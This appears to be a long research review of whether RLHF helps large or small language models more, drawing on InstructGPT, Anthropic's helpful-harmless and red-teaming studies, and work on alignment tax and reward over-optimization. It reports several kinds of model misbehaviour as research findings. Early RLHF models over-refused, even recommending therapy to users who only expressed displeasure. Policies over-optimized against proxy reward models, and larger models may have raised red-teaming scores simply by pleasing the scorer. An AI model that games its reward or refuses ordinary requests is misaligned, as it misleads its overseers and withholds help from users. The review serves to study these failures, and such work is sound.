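The headline comparison is arguably unfair to GPT-3, because pretraining taught it to continue text, and a request is often followed by another request. Asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, 175B GPT-3 produced three more writing assignments. Given a recipe for stuffed zucchini and asked for a shopping list, it produced the baking time. The researchers chose the French prompt to show InstructGPT following instructions in another language, and the recipe was one of five prompts they picked out of 15 to show a range of tasks, but they did not pick among the outputs. A labeler's preference for a dull story over three writing assignments doesn't show which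 model knows more about Greece.

Testing GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt partly addresses this objection. Two of the researchers competed to write the prompt. Each spent an hour with GPT-3 and entered two candidates, and the one that gave GPT-3 the highest reward-model score won. At 175B, the prompt cut InstructGPT's lead from 301 Elo to 156, so about half of the original lead came from failures that a page of examples could fix. The 1.3B InstructGPT still did better than the prompted 175B GPT-3.

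However, two hours spent on a prefix is little work compared with that of 40 contractors, and the same prefix was used for stories, questions and classification. A customer building a product would write a prompt for their specific task. With more thorough prompting, GPT-3 might have been rated above the 1.3B model, and the paper does not report how far ahead the 1.3B model was.

Comparing InstructGPT with the FLAN and T0 models helps separate the effect of learning to recognise instructions from the effect of the rest of its training. Both models had been trained on about a million examples of instructions followed by answers, yet labelers preferred 175B InstructGPT nearly four times in five. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to the data. Public collections consist largely of tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering. These made up about 18% of customers'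 requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Evidently, it also mattered that the training covered the kinds of request customers made and the labelers' idea of a good answer. But all of these models had 175 billion parameters, so the comparison doesn't show how a small InstructGPT would fare against a large model with other instruction training.

### Prompts written for InstructGPT

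The test prompts also favoured InstructGPT, because customers had written them for an earlier version of it. The paper acknowledges that this probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so the researchers repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. These prompts tend to set up a pattern for the model to continue instead of giving an instruction. To get a boy's name, for example, one sample in the paper lists two names and leaves the third line blank. The researchers left the few-shot prefix out of this test because customers had already written the prompts to suit GPT-3.

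The results did not change significantly when GPT-3 was tested under conditions its users had chosen. Because the researchers did not choose those conditions, this is better evidence against the charge of unfairness than the test with their own prompt. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's announcement of the models, also reports that labelers significantly preferred InstructGPT on both sets of prompts.

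The one exception to the general pattern was that the PPO-ptx models did slightly worse at larger sizes. The paper neither explains this nor gives numbers in the text. If this means that the larger models had lower win rates against the 175B SFT model on prompts customers wrote for GPT-3 than on those written for InstructGPT, then PPO improved the largest model a little less on the GPT-3 prompts. The gain from RLHF would then depend on who wrote the prompts, and more so for large models than for small ones. The evidence is weak because the difference is slight and unexplained, but it is a reason not to treat the same-size gain at 175B as a fixed property of the model.

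### Labelers and users

The people who judged InstructGPT had also supplied its training data, as in the summarization study. To see how much this mattered, the researchers hired a separate group from the same vendors. These held-out labelers had produced none of the training data and had not taken the screening test. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original labelers, and they, too, rated InstructGPT at every size far above the GPT-3 baselines. They agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the original group.

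A test with reward models gave a similar result. The researchers divided the labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the training groups' choices 72.4% of the time and the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time. Reward models therefore learn something specific to their own labelers, but the difference of less than three percentage points is far too small to produce an 85% win rate.

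Neither test involved the customers who wrote the prompts. Labelers had to guess what a customer wanted, and they could not see where the answer would be used. The 19 labelers who answered a survey were mostly young, and the largest nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. Labelers also followed OpenAI's instructions, which told them to reward humility. The researchers suspect that this encouraged InstructGPT to hedge. When they asked the 175B model what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it listed the factors that made accurate prediction impossible before suggesting that the pumpkin might break.

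OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) reports that customers on average preferred using InstructGPT to using the pretrained models, although some found its answers significantly less creative. OpenAI had not noticed this loss of creativity from public benchmarks. It could matter to many users, since nearly half of the prompts asked for new text. The post gives no win rates or model sizes, and the versions on sale were trained slightly differently from those in the paper. It is evidence that customers liked the effects of human feedback, but not that they would have chosen a 1.3B model over a 175B one.

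### What the feedback cost

The paper measures compute in petaflop/s-days, each the work of a machine that performs a million billion operations per second for a day. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Training the 175B SFT model took 4.9, and training the 175B PPO-ptx model took 60, or 1.6% of the compute used for pretraining.

Those figures leave out the labelers' work and the many trial runs that preceded each training run. OpenAI says the human feedback took about 20,000 hours, or 500 hours (about three months of full-time work) for each of 40 contractors. According to Ouyang and colleagues, data collection and experimental runs together still cost only "a fraction" of what OpenAI spent on GPT-3, though they do not say what fraction. A developer can also reuse the labels, as OpenAI did for all three model sizes, which lowers their cost per model.

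In 2022, OpenAI had to decide whether to build a model larger than GPT-3. With the same amount of text, the computing needed for pretraining grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so a model a hundred times larger would have taken about 364,000 petaflop/s-days, some 6,000 times as much as the PPO-ptx run. That difference strongly favors feedback, but how the benefits compare is less certain. The experiment measured how ratings of raw models changed between 1.3 and 175 billion parameters, and another hundredfold increase might have had a larger or smaller effect.

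A developer can also combine the two approaches by pretraining a larger model and then training it on the same human data. The argument about computing is most useful for deciding what to do next with an existing model. Human feedback raised the raw model's rating by 301 Elo and took 1.6% as much computing as had already gone into the model, so it was worthwhile even if a larger model would eventually have given users more.

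A model with 1.3 billion parameters also needs roughly 1/135 as much computing per token as one with 175 billion. If labelers prefer the smaller model's answers, a company whose customers make similar requests can use it and need far less computing for every answer. This conclusion requires no assumption about larger models, but it does assume that the customers share the labelers' preferences.

### Why a preferred model can know less

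This doesn't mean that the 1.3B model can do as much as the 175B one. OpenAI says the training "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that were difficult to elicit with prompts alone. Fine-tuning used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, so the model had little opportunity to learn new facts or skills, but it could learn to use its existing abilities when asked.

An invented example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Suppose a small model is able to answer 50% of users' requests well and a large one 80%, but as raw models both respond to the actual request only 20% of the time. The small model then gives good answers to 10% of requests and the large one to 16%. If human feedback makes the small model respond to the actual request 90% of the time, its good answers rise to 45%. That is almost three times the raw large model's rate, although the small model is still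 able to answer fewer requests well.

The labelers' detailed ratings fit this account. Besides choosing between answers, they recorded specific faults. InstructGPT attempted the right task more often than GPT-3 and was better at obeying explicit limits, such as a request to answer in two paragraphs. On tasks where the prompt itself contained all the necessary information, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. None of these improvements requires more knowledge of the world. (The paper combines the three model sizes in its main chart of these ratings, so they illustrate what feedback changed more than how the change depended on size.)

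The choice of prompts also helped hide differences in knowledge. When a prompt asks for a story or a list of ideas, labelers can judge whether the answer suits the request and reads well, and a small model may do both. Its limits would show sooner on a question about an obscure fact or a hard problem. On standard tests of reading, common sense and translation, raw 175B GPT-3 still scores higher than 1.3B InstructGPT.

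If human feedback mainly brings out abilities a model already has, large models should gain more from it because they have more such abilities. In the invented example, the same training raises the large model's share of good answers from 16% to 72%, a larger gain than the small model's in both percentage points and odds. The InstructGPT result is therefore compatible with RLHF giving larger models a bigger improvement over untuned models of the same size, even though the result became famous as an argument for small models.

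## The case that large models benefit and small ones pay a cost

The InstructGPT experiment covered three model sizes and did not settle whether RLHF does more for large models than for small ones. In the same year, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic compared models of seven sizes. Their paper is the usual source for the view that RLHF helps large models and harms small ones, but that view is based entirely on the paper's benchmark results, in which small models lost accuracy and large ones gained it. Crowdworkers preferred models after RLHF to the same models before it, at small sizes as well as large ones.

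### Seven sizes and one body of data

The models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times as large as the next smallest. To collect comparisons, Anthropic had US crowdworkers hold open-ended written conversations with a model that offered two replies at every turn. Workers on the helpfulness task asked for help with anything that could be done in text and chose the more helpful and honest reply. Workers on the harmlessness task tried to provoke harmful replies, for example by asking for help planning a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful one. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Roughly 20 workers supplied about 80% of the data, so the reward models were trained mainly on the preferences of a small group.

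| Batch | Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Context-distilled 52B model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | Best of several replies (usually 16) from the same kind of model, as scored by a reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | RLHF models, replaced about once a week for five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |

The first two batches form the "static" data, which most of the paper's results use. For the online batch, the researchers trained the best policy they could, had workers compare its replies, added the new comparisons to the old ones and trained new reward models and policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models to the static ones. Those models were also trained on about 20% more data with better settings, so the researchers ran a controlled test with equal amounts of data and identical settings, and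 the mixture that included online data still performed better. They ran this test only at 52B, so the static models are safer for comparing sizes.

Every policy started from a context-distilled model. The researchers placed a prompt full of helpful conversations in front of other text, half of it pretraining data and half questions and answers from Stack Exchange. At each position in that text, they recorded the raw 52B model's 50 most likely next tokens and their probabilities. They then trained models of all sizes to reproduce those predictions without seeing the prompt. Every model smaller than 52B was therefore learning to imitate a larger one, rather than itself. If that imitation made the small models better at conversation, gains measured from this starting point leave out part of their improvement from the whole procedure.

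For the reinforcement learning, the researchers combined 137,000 prompts from the static data with 369,000 that a large language model had written in the same style. The policy wrote one reply of at most 128 tokens to each prompt, and the researchers used PPO to train the policy on these replies.

### Small models gained in human ratings

The paper plots Elo scores for helpfulness and harmlessness against model size, with separate lines for the context-distilled, static and online models. It prints no table of the scores, but according to its text, RLHF improved even models more than fifty times smaller than the largest (below about a billion parameters). The text also describes the lines for RLHF and context-distilled models as "roughly parallel", so RLHF models gained about the same amount of Elo over context-distilled models of the same size across the range.

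The improvement at small sizes surprised the researchers, because almost all the comparisons used replies from 52B models. The small policies were harder to train stably, but they still ended up with better ratings.

The parallel lines in human ratings do not support the idea that either large or small models gain more from RLHF. Bai and colleagues conclude that RLHF improves helpfulness and harmlessness "by a huge margin" compared with scaling models up, which agrees with OpenAI's results across model sizes.

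They also offer a reason for the parallel lines. During much of the training, the reward rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point:

gain in reward ≈ c × √KL

A small change of size δ to the policy increases the KL divergence in proportion to δ², because the divergence starts at its minimum of zero. The reward grows in proportion to δ, because the policy has not yet been optimized for it and so does not start at a minimum or maximum of reward. The gain in reward is therefore proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, and doubling the gain requires four times the divergence. When policies of different sizes were trained against the same reward model, their reward rose with the square root of the divergence at about the same slope, c. If c does not depend on size, policies that move equally far from their starting points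 gain equally. This argument applies to the reward model's scores, and human ratings fell short of what those scores predicted, so it only roughly explains the chart.

The sampling method could also have affected the lines. An earlier Anthropic test of prompted models used top-p sampling, which limits the choice of each token to the most likely candidates, and larger models led smaller ones by more Elo than in the 2022 chart. The researchers dropped top-p sampling for the new comparisons because RLHF models gave better replies without it. They also dropped it for the context-distilled models, which could have put those models at a disadvantage, since RLHF narrows a model's range of likely words and other models are more apt to pick a strange one. The scores may also have drawn closer together because the crowdworkers or their expectations changed. In either case, size alone appears to matter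 less in the new chart than in the old one, so a small RLHF model looks better beside a large model without RLHF.

Harmlessness is easier to learn than helpfulness. A model can score well on a hostile request just by recognising it as harmful and replying that it can't answer. Some of Anthropic's early RLHF models applied this too widely and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. This happened because workers collecting the data always chose the more harmful reply, which gave the reward model few examples of a good answer to a bad request. The researchers reduced the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts. A rise in a small model's harmlessness rating may therefore reflect little more than learned refusal, which is one reason to consider the two ratings separately.

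Small differences in Elo should also be treated with caution. On helpfulness alone, crowdworkers rated models trained only to be helpful above those trained to be both helpful and harmless. Anthropic then paid professional writers for ideal replies and had crowdworkers compare them with replies from both kinds of model. Crowdworkers preferred the helpful and harmless model's replies to the writers' 56% of the time (57% in the paper's summary), and the purely helpful model's 51% of the time. This reversed the earlier order, presumably because the writers' prompts differed from the workers' usual conversations.

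### Red-teaming at three sizes

Anthropic ran a larger test of harmlessness using the same family of models. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, collected 38,961 attacks from 324 US crowdworkers, who tried to make a model say something harmful without knowing which model they had. They attacked four kinds of model at 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters:

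- a plain model with one example conversation in its prompt;
- a model with 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation;
- the same prompted model with rejection sampling, which discarded the 14 most harmful of 16 replies;
- an RLHF model.

The paper's abstract reports that RLHF models become harder to red-team as they grow, while the other kinds of model show no trend. This pattern appears in only one of the study's two measures, the scores that a reward model gave to the worst reply in each conversation. The other measure is the attackers' rating of their own success, from 0 to 4, after each conversation. These ratings show no clear trend with size for any kind of model.

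Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that the RLHF models were trained to maximize that reward model's scores. Each policy was also trained against a reward model of its own size, so the 52B policy had a better reward model as well as more parameters. The rising scores could mean that larger RLHF models are safer, or that they are better at getting high scores from the kind of model that scored them.

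The attackers' ratings could also have missed a real trend. When three reviewers rated a sample of the conversations, their agreement with one another and the attacker was only 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Ratings this noisy can hide a moderate improvement, even with more than 2,000 attacks on the RLHF model at each size. Neither measure suggests that small models became more harmful. The only evidence that large models gained more safety from RLHF is a score they were trained to raise.

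### The benchmarks

RLHF lowered the benchmark scores of models under about 10 billion parameters. Bai and colleagues averaged accuracy over seven benchmarks, both zero-shot (with no worked examples in the prompt) and few-shot (with some). After RLHF, zero-shot accuracy fell in the smaller models, which is the alignment tax, and rose at 13B and 52B, which the researchers called an "alignment bonus". Few-shot accuracy at 13B and 52B stayed about the same.

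| Benchmark | Task | Zero-shot result at 13B and 52B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | Higher |
| Lambada | Supplying the last word of a passage | Higher |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a plausible continuation | Higher |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science questions | Higher |
| ARC-Easy | Easier school science questions | Higher |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science questions | Higher |
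| TriviaQA | Trivia questions without answer options | No improvement |

The abstract's statement that RLHF improves "almost all" evaluations is thus true only of large models prompted without examples. The threshold of 10 billion parameters is also approximate, because the family has no model between about 3 and 13 billion. RLHF could switch from lowering scores to raising them anywhere in that range.

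The format of the tests made the change look more sudden than it may be. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers listed the options in the prompt, which tends to raise the scores of large models and lower those of small ones. They warn that the resulting jump between sizes is arguably misleading. Benchmarks with rigid answer formats can also mismeasure RLHF models. The training concentrates probability on the kinds of reply that crowdworkers like, so a model that could answer correctly can still give a low probability to the exact words a test expects. For example, the RLHF models were less than a tenth as likely as the others to complete a sentence such as "The CEO was a" with a gendered word.

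On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, RLHF improved the large models' accuracy, and the improvement grew with size. This is the paper's clearest evidence for the view that larger models benefit more. The researchers connect the result with their instruction to crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful". However, they did not expect the workers to check many facts, and workers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. The large models also had much more to gain. RLHF closed a little less than half of the gap between their zero-shot accuracy and the accuracy that models without RLHF reached with worked examples.

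Programming showed the same pattern as the seven benchmarks. The researchers took models with extra training on Python code and gave them the usual RLHF on conversations, which contained very little code. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, small models got worse and large ones got better. The results omit the 3B model because its training was unstable. At 52B, the RLHF model was ahead whether it had one attempt at each problem or a hundred, even after the researchers tuned the sampling settings of both models. But the gain was modest, and the 52B model without RLHF slightly outperformed the RLHF model when its prompt contained a couple of coding examples.

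### Why size might decide the sign

Bai and colleagues attribute the difference to larger models learning more from the same fine-tuning and forgetting less of what they knew before. They cite earlier research for both claims. In their view, good behaviour is one more skill, which a large model can learn while keeping its others.

One of their experiments supports this. They trained reward models on helpfulness and harmlessness together and varied the weight given to the harmlessness comparisons. Giving those comparisons ten times the weight lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the 13-million-parameter model and by 1.5% in the 52B model. The larger model could learn to judge harmlessness with less loss of accuracy on helpfulness. But reward models only score replies, so this is indirect evidence about the policies that write them.

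Newer evidence supports the claim that larger models learn from fewer examples. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, trained Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters until they chose the false answer on at most 10% of held-out TruthfulQA questions. This took almost the same amount of computing at every size. Since each example takes more computing in a larger model, a model ten times as large needed about one eleventh as many examples. The trend was much weaker when the target depended on how many errors a model made before training, so part of the advantage came from the larger models' better starting points. Canale used supervised training of a small component added to a frozen model, so the result doesn't carry over directly to PPO.

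Forgetting can explain why small models lost accuracy but not why large ones gained it, since a model that forgets nothing only keeps its old score. The most likely explanation for the gain, which also fits InstructGPT, is that training makes a model use what it knows when someone simply asks. As a hypothetical example, suppose RLHF makes a small model forget 5 points' worth of answers and a large one 1 point's worth, but also recovers 1 point for the small model and 4 for the large one by teaching them to respond properly to a question without examples. Zero-shot accuracy then falls by 4 points in the small model and rises by 3 in the large one. When the prompt includes examples, both models can already tell what the question requires, so RLHF recovers nothing and only the forgetting affects their scores. The large model would lose just 1 point, which would be hard to detect.

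The results at 13B and 52B fit this account, since zero-shot accuracy rose and few-shot accuracy didn't change. The programming result fits too, because a prompt with examples helped the large model at least as much as RLHF did. TriviaQA depends on remembering facts and gives no answer options, so a model gains less from understanding the task. On this account, the alignment bonus is real for a user who types a plain question, but it doesn't mean that RLHF taught the large model more science.

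Training that improves human ratings can make even large models worse at predicting text. The researchers also tested their Python-trained models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on answers from Stack Overflow, a question site for programmers. After RLHF, the models were better at distinguishing popular answers from unpopular ones but worse at predicting the text of either. The researchers attribute this to RLHF's different objective. Ouyang and colleagues saw a similar split before any reinforcement learning. After one pass through the demonstrations, their SFT models began to overfit and got worse at predicting new ones, but labelers preferred models that had made more passes.

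Small models may also have lost accuracy for reasons other than forgetting. The comparisons came from 52B models, which the researchers mention as a possible cause of the difference between sizes. If each policy in the main series trained against a reward model of its own size, as those in the red-teaming study did, the small policies also had the least accurate reward models. The small policies were less stable in training, with almost no KL penalty to keep them near their starting points. Collecting new comparisons of a small model's own replies would have shown how much of the loss came from using comparisons from 52B models, but the paper does not include this test.

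### InstructGPT's benchmark losses

Size alone does not easily explain OpenAI's results. InstructGPT's largest model has more than three times as many parameters as Anthropic's largest, yet Ouyang and colleagues describe benchmark losses as a general effect of their PPO training. Performance fell below GPT-3's on the reading comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP, on HellaSwag, and on French-to-English translation. HellaSwag is one of the benchmarks on which Anthropic's large models improved.

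OpenAI dealt with the losses by changing the training objective. In the notation used earlier for the reward, the policy maximizes

E[ R(x, y) ] + γ E_pretrain[ log π(x) ]

The first average is the usual reward with its KL penalty, taken over customers' prompts and the policy's answers. The second is taken over ordinary pretraining text and rises when the policy assigns that text a higher probability. The coefficient γ sets the weight of the second average, which is zero in plain PPO and positive in PPO-ptx.

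The KL penalty alone gives weaker protection because it applies only to the answers the policy writes during training. A policy trained on requests for stories and lists is not directly penalized for getting worse at French. The extra term uses pretraining text, which covers a far wider range of language, so it counters losses that the reward and the KL penalty don't address. According to Ouyang and colleagues, it greatly reduced the benchmark losses without lowering the labelers' ratings.

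If a developer can remove most of the tax and keep the ratings, as in this result, then high ratings don't require the tax. The result also shows that the training recipe can change the size of the tax while the number of parameters stays the same. Anthropic's large models needed no such remedy, although Anthropic mixed no pretraining text into their RLHF training and used a negligible KL penalty. The two recipes also differed in their prompts, data and use of demonstrations, any of which could explain why one company saw losses where the other saw gains.

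On TruthfulQA, however, OpenAI's results show a size effect in the same direction as Anthropic's. Human judges found InstructGPT's answers truthful and informative more often than GPT-3's, except that the 1.3B PPO-ptx model did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. PPO-ptx adds pretraining text to RLHF to limit the loss of skills, and that text may also have preserved GPT-3's tendency to repeat popular errors, though this is a guess based on one small difference. The InstructGPT paper is also inconsistent about the size of the overall improvement. In its introduction, InstructGPT gives truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but the results section calls the gains "small but significant".

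Labelers nonetheless preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT to GPT-3, so the same small model gained in ratings and lost on a test.

### Size or recipe

Later evidence makes a fixed boundary at 10 billion parameters look unlikely. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) applies the same alignment method to two base models of nearly equal size. The method adds a small component to each model, and a setting, λ, controls the component's influence. The table gives scores with λ at 0 and at 2.

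| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 59.8 → 60.0 | 71.4 → 69.3 |
| CMMLU (exam questions in Chinese) | 47.6 → 48.0 | 81.8 → 80.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 57.0 → 54.7 | 82.2 → 65.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 54.3 → 61.1 | 56.4 → 61.1 |

The Qwen model lost nearly 17 points in mathematics and the Llama model about 2. Both are below Anthropic's size boundary, yet the Llama model lost almost nothing on three of the four tests and gained on the fourth. The Qwen model started from a much higher score in mathematics and so had more to lose. Its pretraining may also have left that skill more fragile. The method differs from PPO, so these results are weak evidence about the losses under Anthropic's recipe, but they show that losses can vary widely between models of similar size.

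Some side effects of alignment training can be larger in larger models. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) uses the term for a loss of variety, in which all ten of a model's answers to a question mean the same thing. In the 14B Qwen3 model, this happened on 1.0% of questions before alignment training and 28.5% after it. The figure after training was 5.5% for a 3B Llama model, 1.0% for a 7B Mistral model and 0.5% for Tulu-3, an 8B model with a different training sequence. The largest model lost the most variety, but each model also came from a different family or recipe, so the comparison can't show that size was the cause. Still, the result is a reason not to treat "alignment tax" as one quantity that shrinks as models grow.

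Research on reducing the alignment tax often tests only models of similar size. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) measures forgetting in a 7B Qwen model and an 8B Llama model after training on Anthropic's published comparisons. Both models had already been instruction-tuned, unlike the ones Anthropic started from. Such studies can compare ways of choosing data, but these two models are too close in size to show how the tax changes with scale.

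In a review of how alignment problems change with scale, Canale still relies on the 2022 paper and an earlier Anthropic study for the claim that the alignment tax shrinks in larger models. The earlier study's results are mixed. Prompting a large model to behave well generally reduced its accuracy only slightly, but on Lambada there was a loss that did not depend on model size. The review also cites evidence that the tax behaves like forgetting and that averaging model weights reduces it. This evidence supports Anthropic's explanation for the losses and gives developers another way to reduce them without adding parameters.

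Canale's own experiments cover a wide enough range of model sizes, but they use MMLU only as a safeguard. A training run counted as successful only if the model's MMLU score stayed within two points of where it began. The experiments therefore measure how much training a model needs when it may not lose much accuracy, but they don't show how much accuracy each size would lose under ordinary RLHF.

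The same paper proposes a better comparison, training models of every size to the same level of safety and then measuring what each has lost. Anthropic instead gave every size the same kind of training, so if a small policy moved further from its starting point than a large one, part of its tax came from moving further. Canale would also let the tax be negative, so that gains and losses are measured on the same scale, and would express it as the amount of pretraining compute that the lost accuracy is worth. For ratings, the equivalent test would train each size until raters preferred it to its own starting point by the same Elo margin, using comparisons of its own replies, once with pretraining text in the updates and once without.

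## The case that larger models gain less from the same reward model

In Anthropic's 2022 chart of human ratings, small and large policies gained about the same Elo from RLHF. But when Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained two policies of different sizes against the same reward model, the larger one improved less (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, 2022). Hou, Du and colleagues saw the same pattern in policies of up to 200 billion parameters (*Does RLHF Scale?*, 2024).

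Neither study had people rate the trained policies. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of raters, and Hou and colleagues used tests of mathematics, programming and science. How well the results apply to human ratings depends on why the gain shrinks. Larger policies may have less left to improve, or a reward model that is accurate enough for a small policy may be too inaccurate for a large one. In the second case, a developer could restore the gain by enlarging the reward model along with the policy.

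### Over-optimization against a stand-in for people

Gao and colleagues designed their experiment to measure over-optimization, which they treat as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Measuring it with human raters would have required many comparisons, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the standard of quality instead. They had this "gold" model choose between pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of its choices. They then optimized a policy against one of the smaller models, the proxy, and used the gold model to check whether the policy's answers were improving.

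They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy itself stays the same. It writes n answers to a prompt, and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, PPO changes the policy, in these runs without a KL penalty. The researchers measured how far each method had moved the answers from the starting policy by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the divergence has an exact formula:

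KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Keeping the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of 5.9, and keeping the best of 60,000 gives 10.0. The gold score then followed a different curve for each method:

best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

R is the rise in the average gold score since the start. The coefficient α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimization lowers it. Both depend on the method and the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000. They warn that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

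Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. Setting the slope to zero puts the best-of-n peak at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β). The reinforcement learning peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a gain of β times that distance. In the reinforcement learning runs, larger proxy reward models had a smaller β and almost the same α. A small change in β can move the peak a long way. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.4 for β, the peak gain is 1.8, at a KL divergence of 20. If β falls to 0.3, the peak gain is 3.1, at a divergence of 106. A larger reward model therefore lets a developer train for longer and gain more from the training.

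Gao and colleagues attribute β mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. A KL penalty did not measurably raise the gold score at a given divergence. It had the same effect as stopping the training early, though the researchers suspect this result is sensitive to their settings.

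One question in the experiment was what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and its gold score was 0.48. Among 100 answers, the proxy's highest-scored answer was a description of a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell to −0.34. Among 30,000 answers, the proxy scored a pompous definition of a pothole highest, and its gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold model can also be wrong, and the experiment can't detect an improvement that the gold model misses.

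### The smaller gain of the larger policy

Gao and colleagues used a 1.2B-parameter policy for most of their study, but they also tested a 6B policy to see whether policy size mattered. They compared the two using proxy reward models of the same size, 12 million parameters. Both policies had first been trained on the InstructGPT demonstrations. The 6B policy started with a higher gold score and remained better overall, but its score rose less from start to peak than the 1.2B policy's. The difference was clearest with best-of-n. The researchers repeated the reinforcement learning runs with a 3B proxy, 250 times as large, and saw similar results.

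The researchers had expected the larger policy to over-optimize sooner, because a more capable model might find the proxy reward model's mistakes faster. Instead, the two policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy score and gold score was almost the same for both. The larger policy also moved less far from its starting point in the same number of training steps. On this evidence, the larger policy's smaller gain did not come from exploiting the proxy more.

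Gao and colleagues suggest a Bayesian explanation, in which the starting policy is the prior and the reward is the evidence that updates it. A larger policy may model the human demonstrations better, which would improve the prior but leave the update about the same. This would explain the equal over-optimization better than it would explain the unequal gains.

The result is at best suggestive evidence that larger policies gain less in general. It covers only two sizes, one just five times as large as the other, and the paper describes the test as brief. The researchers mostly used default PPO settings, which may have suited one size better. They also rescaled the gold scores to a common spread, so a point no longer converts to the usual 174 Elo, and the difference between the two sizes can't be converted directly into human ratings.

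### Why a better policy may have less to gain

A simple model of selection shows how a larger policy could gain less without over-optimizing much more. Suppose the quality of a policy's answers to a prompt varies, and the proxy's score is the true quality plus random noise. When quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, Gao and colleagues show that selecting for a high proxy score raises true quality by

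gain in quality = gain in proxy score × V_quality / (V_quality + V_noise)

where V is a variance. If the two variances are equal, half of the gain in proxy score is real. Now suppose a larger policy writes fewer bad answers, so that its variance in quality is only half as large, while the noise stays the same. Just a third of the gain in proxy score is then real. The proxy scores are also less spread out, so the same selection raises them by 13% less. Together these changes cut the gain in quality by 42%, but they widen the gap between proxy and true quality by only 15%. That is close to what Gao and colleagues saw, although they did not report how much each policy's answers varied.

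A newer theoretical result also makes the gain depend on this variation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove an upper limit on the gain for normally distributed rewards:

gain ≤ σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Here σ is the standard deviation of true reward among the possible answers, K is the KL divergence the policy may use, M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Since the limit is proportional to σ, a policy whose answers are all about equally good has little to gain, however many comparisons people supply. Adding comparisons raises the limit slowly, since going from 600 to 300,000 increases √log M by only 40%. In experiments with a 70B gold model and a single 4B policy, a curve based on √log M fitted the peak gains well. This supports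 the formula's predicted effect of adding comparisons, but the experiments didn't test the effect of policy size.

The noise may also grow as answers improve. Bai and colleagues tested one of their later reward models on comparisons from three stages of their project. It predicted the crowdworkers' choices 74% of the time for replies from the earliest models, 70% for replies already filtered by a reward model, and 67% for replies from RLHF policies. If a larger policy starts with better answers, the same reward model will probably be less accurate at telling them apart. The larger policy would then gain less both because its answers are already good and because the reward model ranks them less accurately. A better reward model could recover part of the difference.

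### From 9 to 200 billion parameters

Hou and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, used the company's GLM models with 9, 32 and roughly 200 billion parameters. They trained their reward models on human preferences for general conversation (about 40% of the data) and on correct-or-incorrect labels for mathematics and programming (the rest). To test the effect of policy size, they kept the reward model and the training method fixed and averaged the gain over three benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems).

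With a 32B reward model, the average gain fell steadily from 4.4% for the 9B policy to 1.9% for the 200B policy. With a 200B reward model, the gain also shrank as policy size increased. Hou and colleagues call this decline in gains inverse scaling, though the larger policies still improved.

The percentages are evidently percentage points, because the paper's scores for the 9B policy give nearly the same figure. These runs sampled four answers to each prompt during training. The last column is calculated from the other three columns.

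| 9B policy | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 48.2 | 27.8 | 21.0 | 32.3 |
| After PPO with a 9B reward model | 51.4 | 30.1 | 24.0 | 35.2 |
| After PPO with a 32B reward model | 53.5 | 32.6 | 24.3 | 36.8 |

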